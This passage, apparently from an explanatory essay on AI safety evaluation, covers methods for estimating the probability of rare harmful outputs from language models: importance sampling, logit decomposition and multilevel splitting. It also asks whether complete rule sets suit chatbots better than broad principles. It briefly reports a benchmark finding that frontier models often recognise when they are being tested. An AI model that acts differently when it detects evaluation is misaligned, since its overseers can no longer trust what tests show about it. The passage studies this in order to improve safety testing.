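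To avoid sampling so many answers, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled k answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if a judge model labels it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe model. Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe one. It will appear about 100 times in 1,000 samples from the unsafe model. Each appearance is weighted by p(x)/q(x), which is 1/10,000, so the estimate is (100 × 1/10,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the answer's probability under the original model.

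This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals, and any mistakes the judge makes affect its estimates. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random between the data for making the forecast and the data for checking it, so nearly every request must have had versions in both. The experiment therefore shows that one can forecast the effect of new wordings, but it didn't test forecasts for new kinds of request.

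### Estimates from a model's internals

Importance sampling works only if testers can find some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a method without this limitation. They tried to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran three small models on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

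*Quadratic logit decomposition* takes the numbers a model computes just before it chooses a token and splits them into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines each of 65,536 examples of the first part with each of 65,536 examples of the second, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the target token.

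Suppose a token appears only if both parts take unusual values, and each part does so once in 10,000 inputs. In 65,536 runs, testers would see each unusual value six or seven times but would probably never see both in the same run. If the two parts are independent, the method correctly estimates the token's probability at about one in 100 million. If the unusual values tend to occur together, the estimate is too low.

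The method beat ordinary sampling, but two forms of importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods based on a model's internals, because some failures may be too hard to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

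*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the assumption of independence with a series of smaller steps. The method scores how close the model's activations are to producing the target token, keeps the highest-scoring cases, generates variations of them, and repeats. If one case in ten reaches each new score level and there are eight levels, the estimated probability is 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. This method was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's decomposition. But the decomposition tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit. The new method also relies on a simplified description of the model's normal activations, and its estimates are biased if that description is wrong.

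*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of some simple networks from their parameters, with less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy. However, these networks are untrained and have random parameters. The language models in both studies of rare tokens have at most four layers, and a single token is much easier to define than a harmful plan.

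Every forecast from tests also assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as in testing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them, which undermines inferences from test behaviour to behaviour in use.

### Is completeness the wrong goal?

A complete set of rules may not be worth pursuing if nobody can list the situations a chatbot will face. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that models need to understand the reasons for their instructions to apply broad principles to new situations. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, describes this as a hope that a model that can understand reasons will generalise better than one trained to follow rules. For example, an understanding of why cars must not hit people would cover not only jaywalkers but also someone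 pushing a bicycle, or a situation nobody has thought of, which a rule about jaywalkers would miss.

This is a good argument against writing a rule for everything, but relying on a model's judgement makes testing more important, because testers need to know whether that judgement holds up in situations they haven't tried. The results on rewordings give little reason to assume that it does. Broad principles also make each test harder to mark. Three judges agreed only moderately when they applied the Model Spec, which contains many specific rules, and they might well agree less on what good judgement requires. Anthropic itself accepts that specific rules can make a model more predictable.

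Completeness is still achievable for narrower tasks. An airline that uses a language model only to handle refunds can list its fare types, the reasons for cancelling and the languages it supports, and test every combination. Customers can type anything, so the airline also has to test whether the model declines requests unrelated to refunds, and no list will cover all of those requests.
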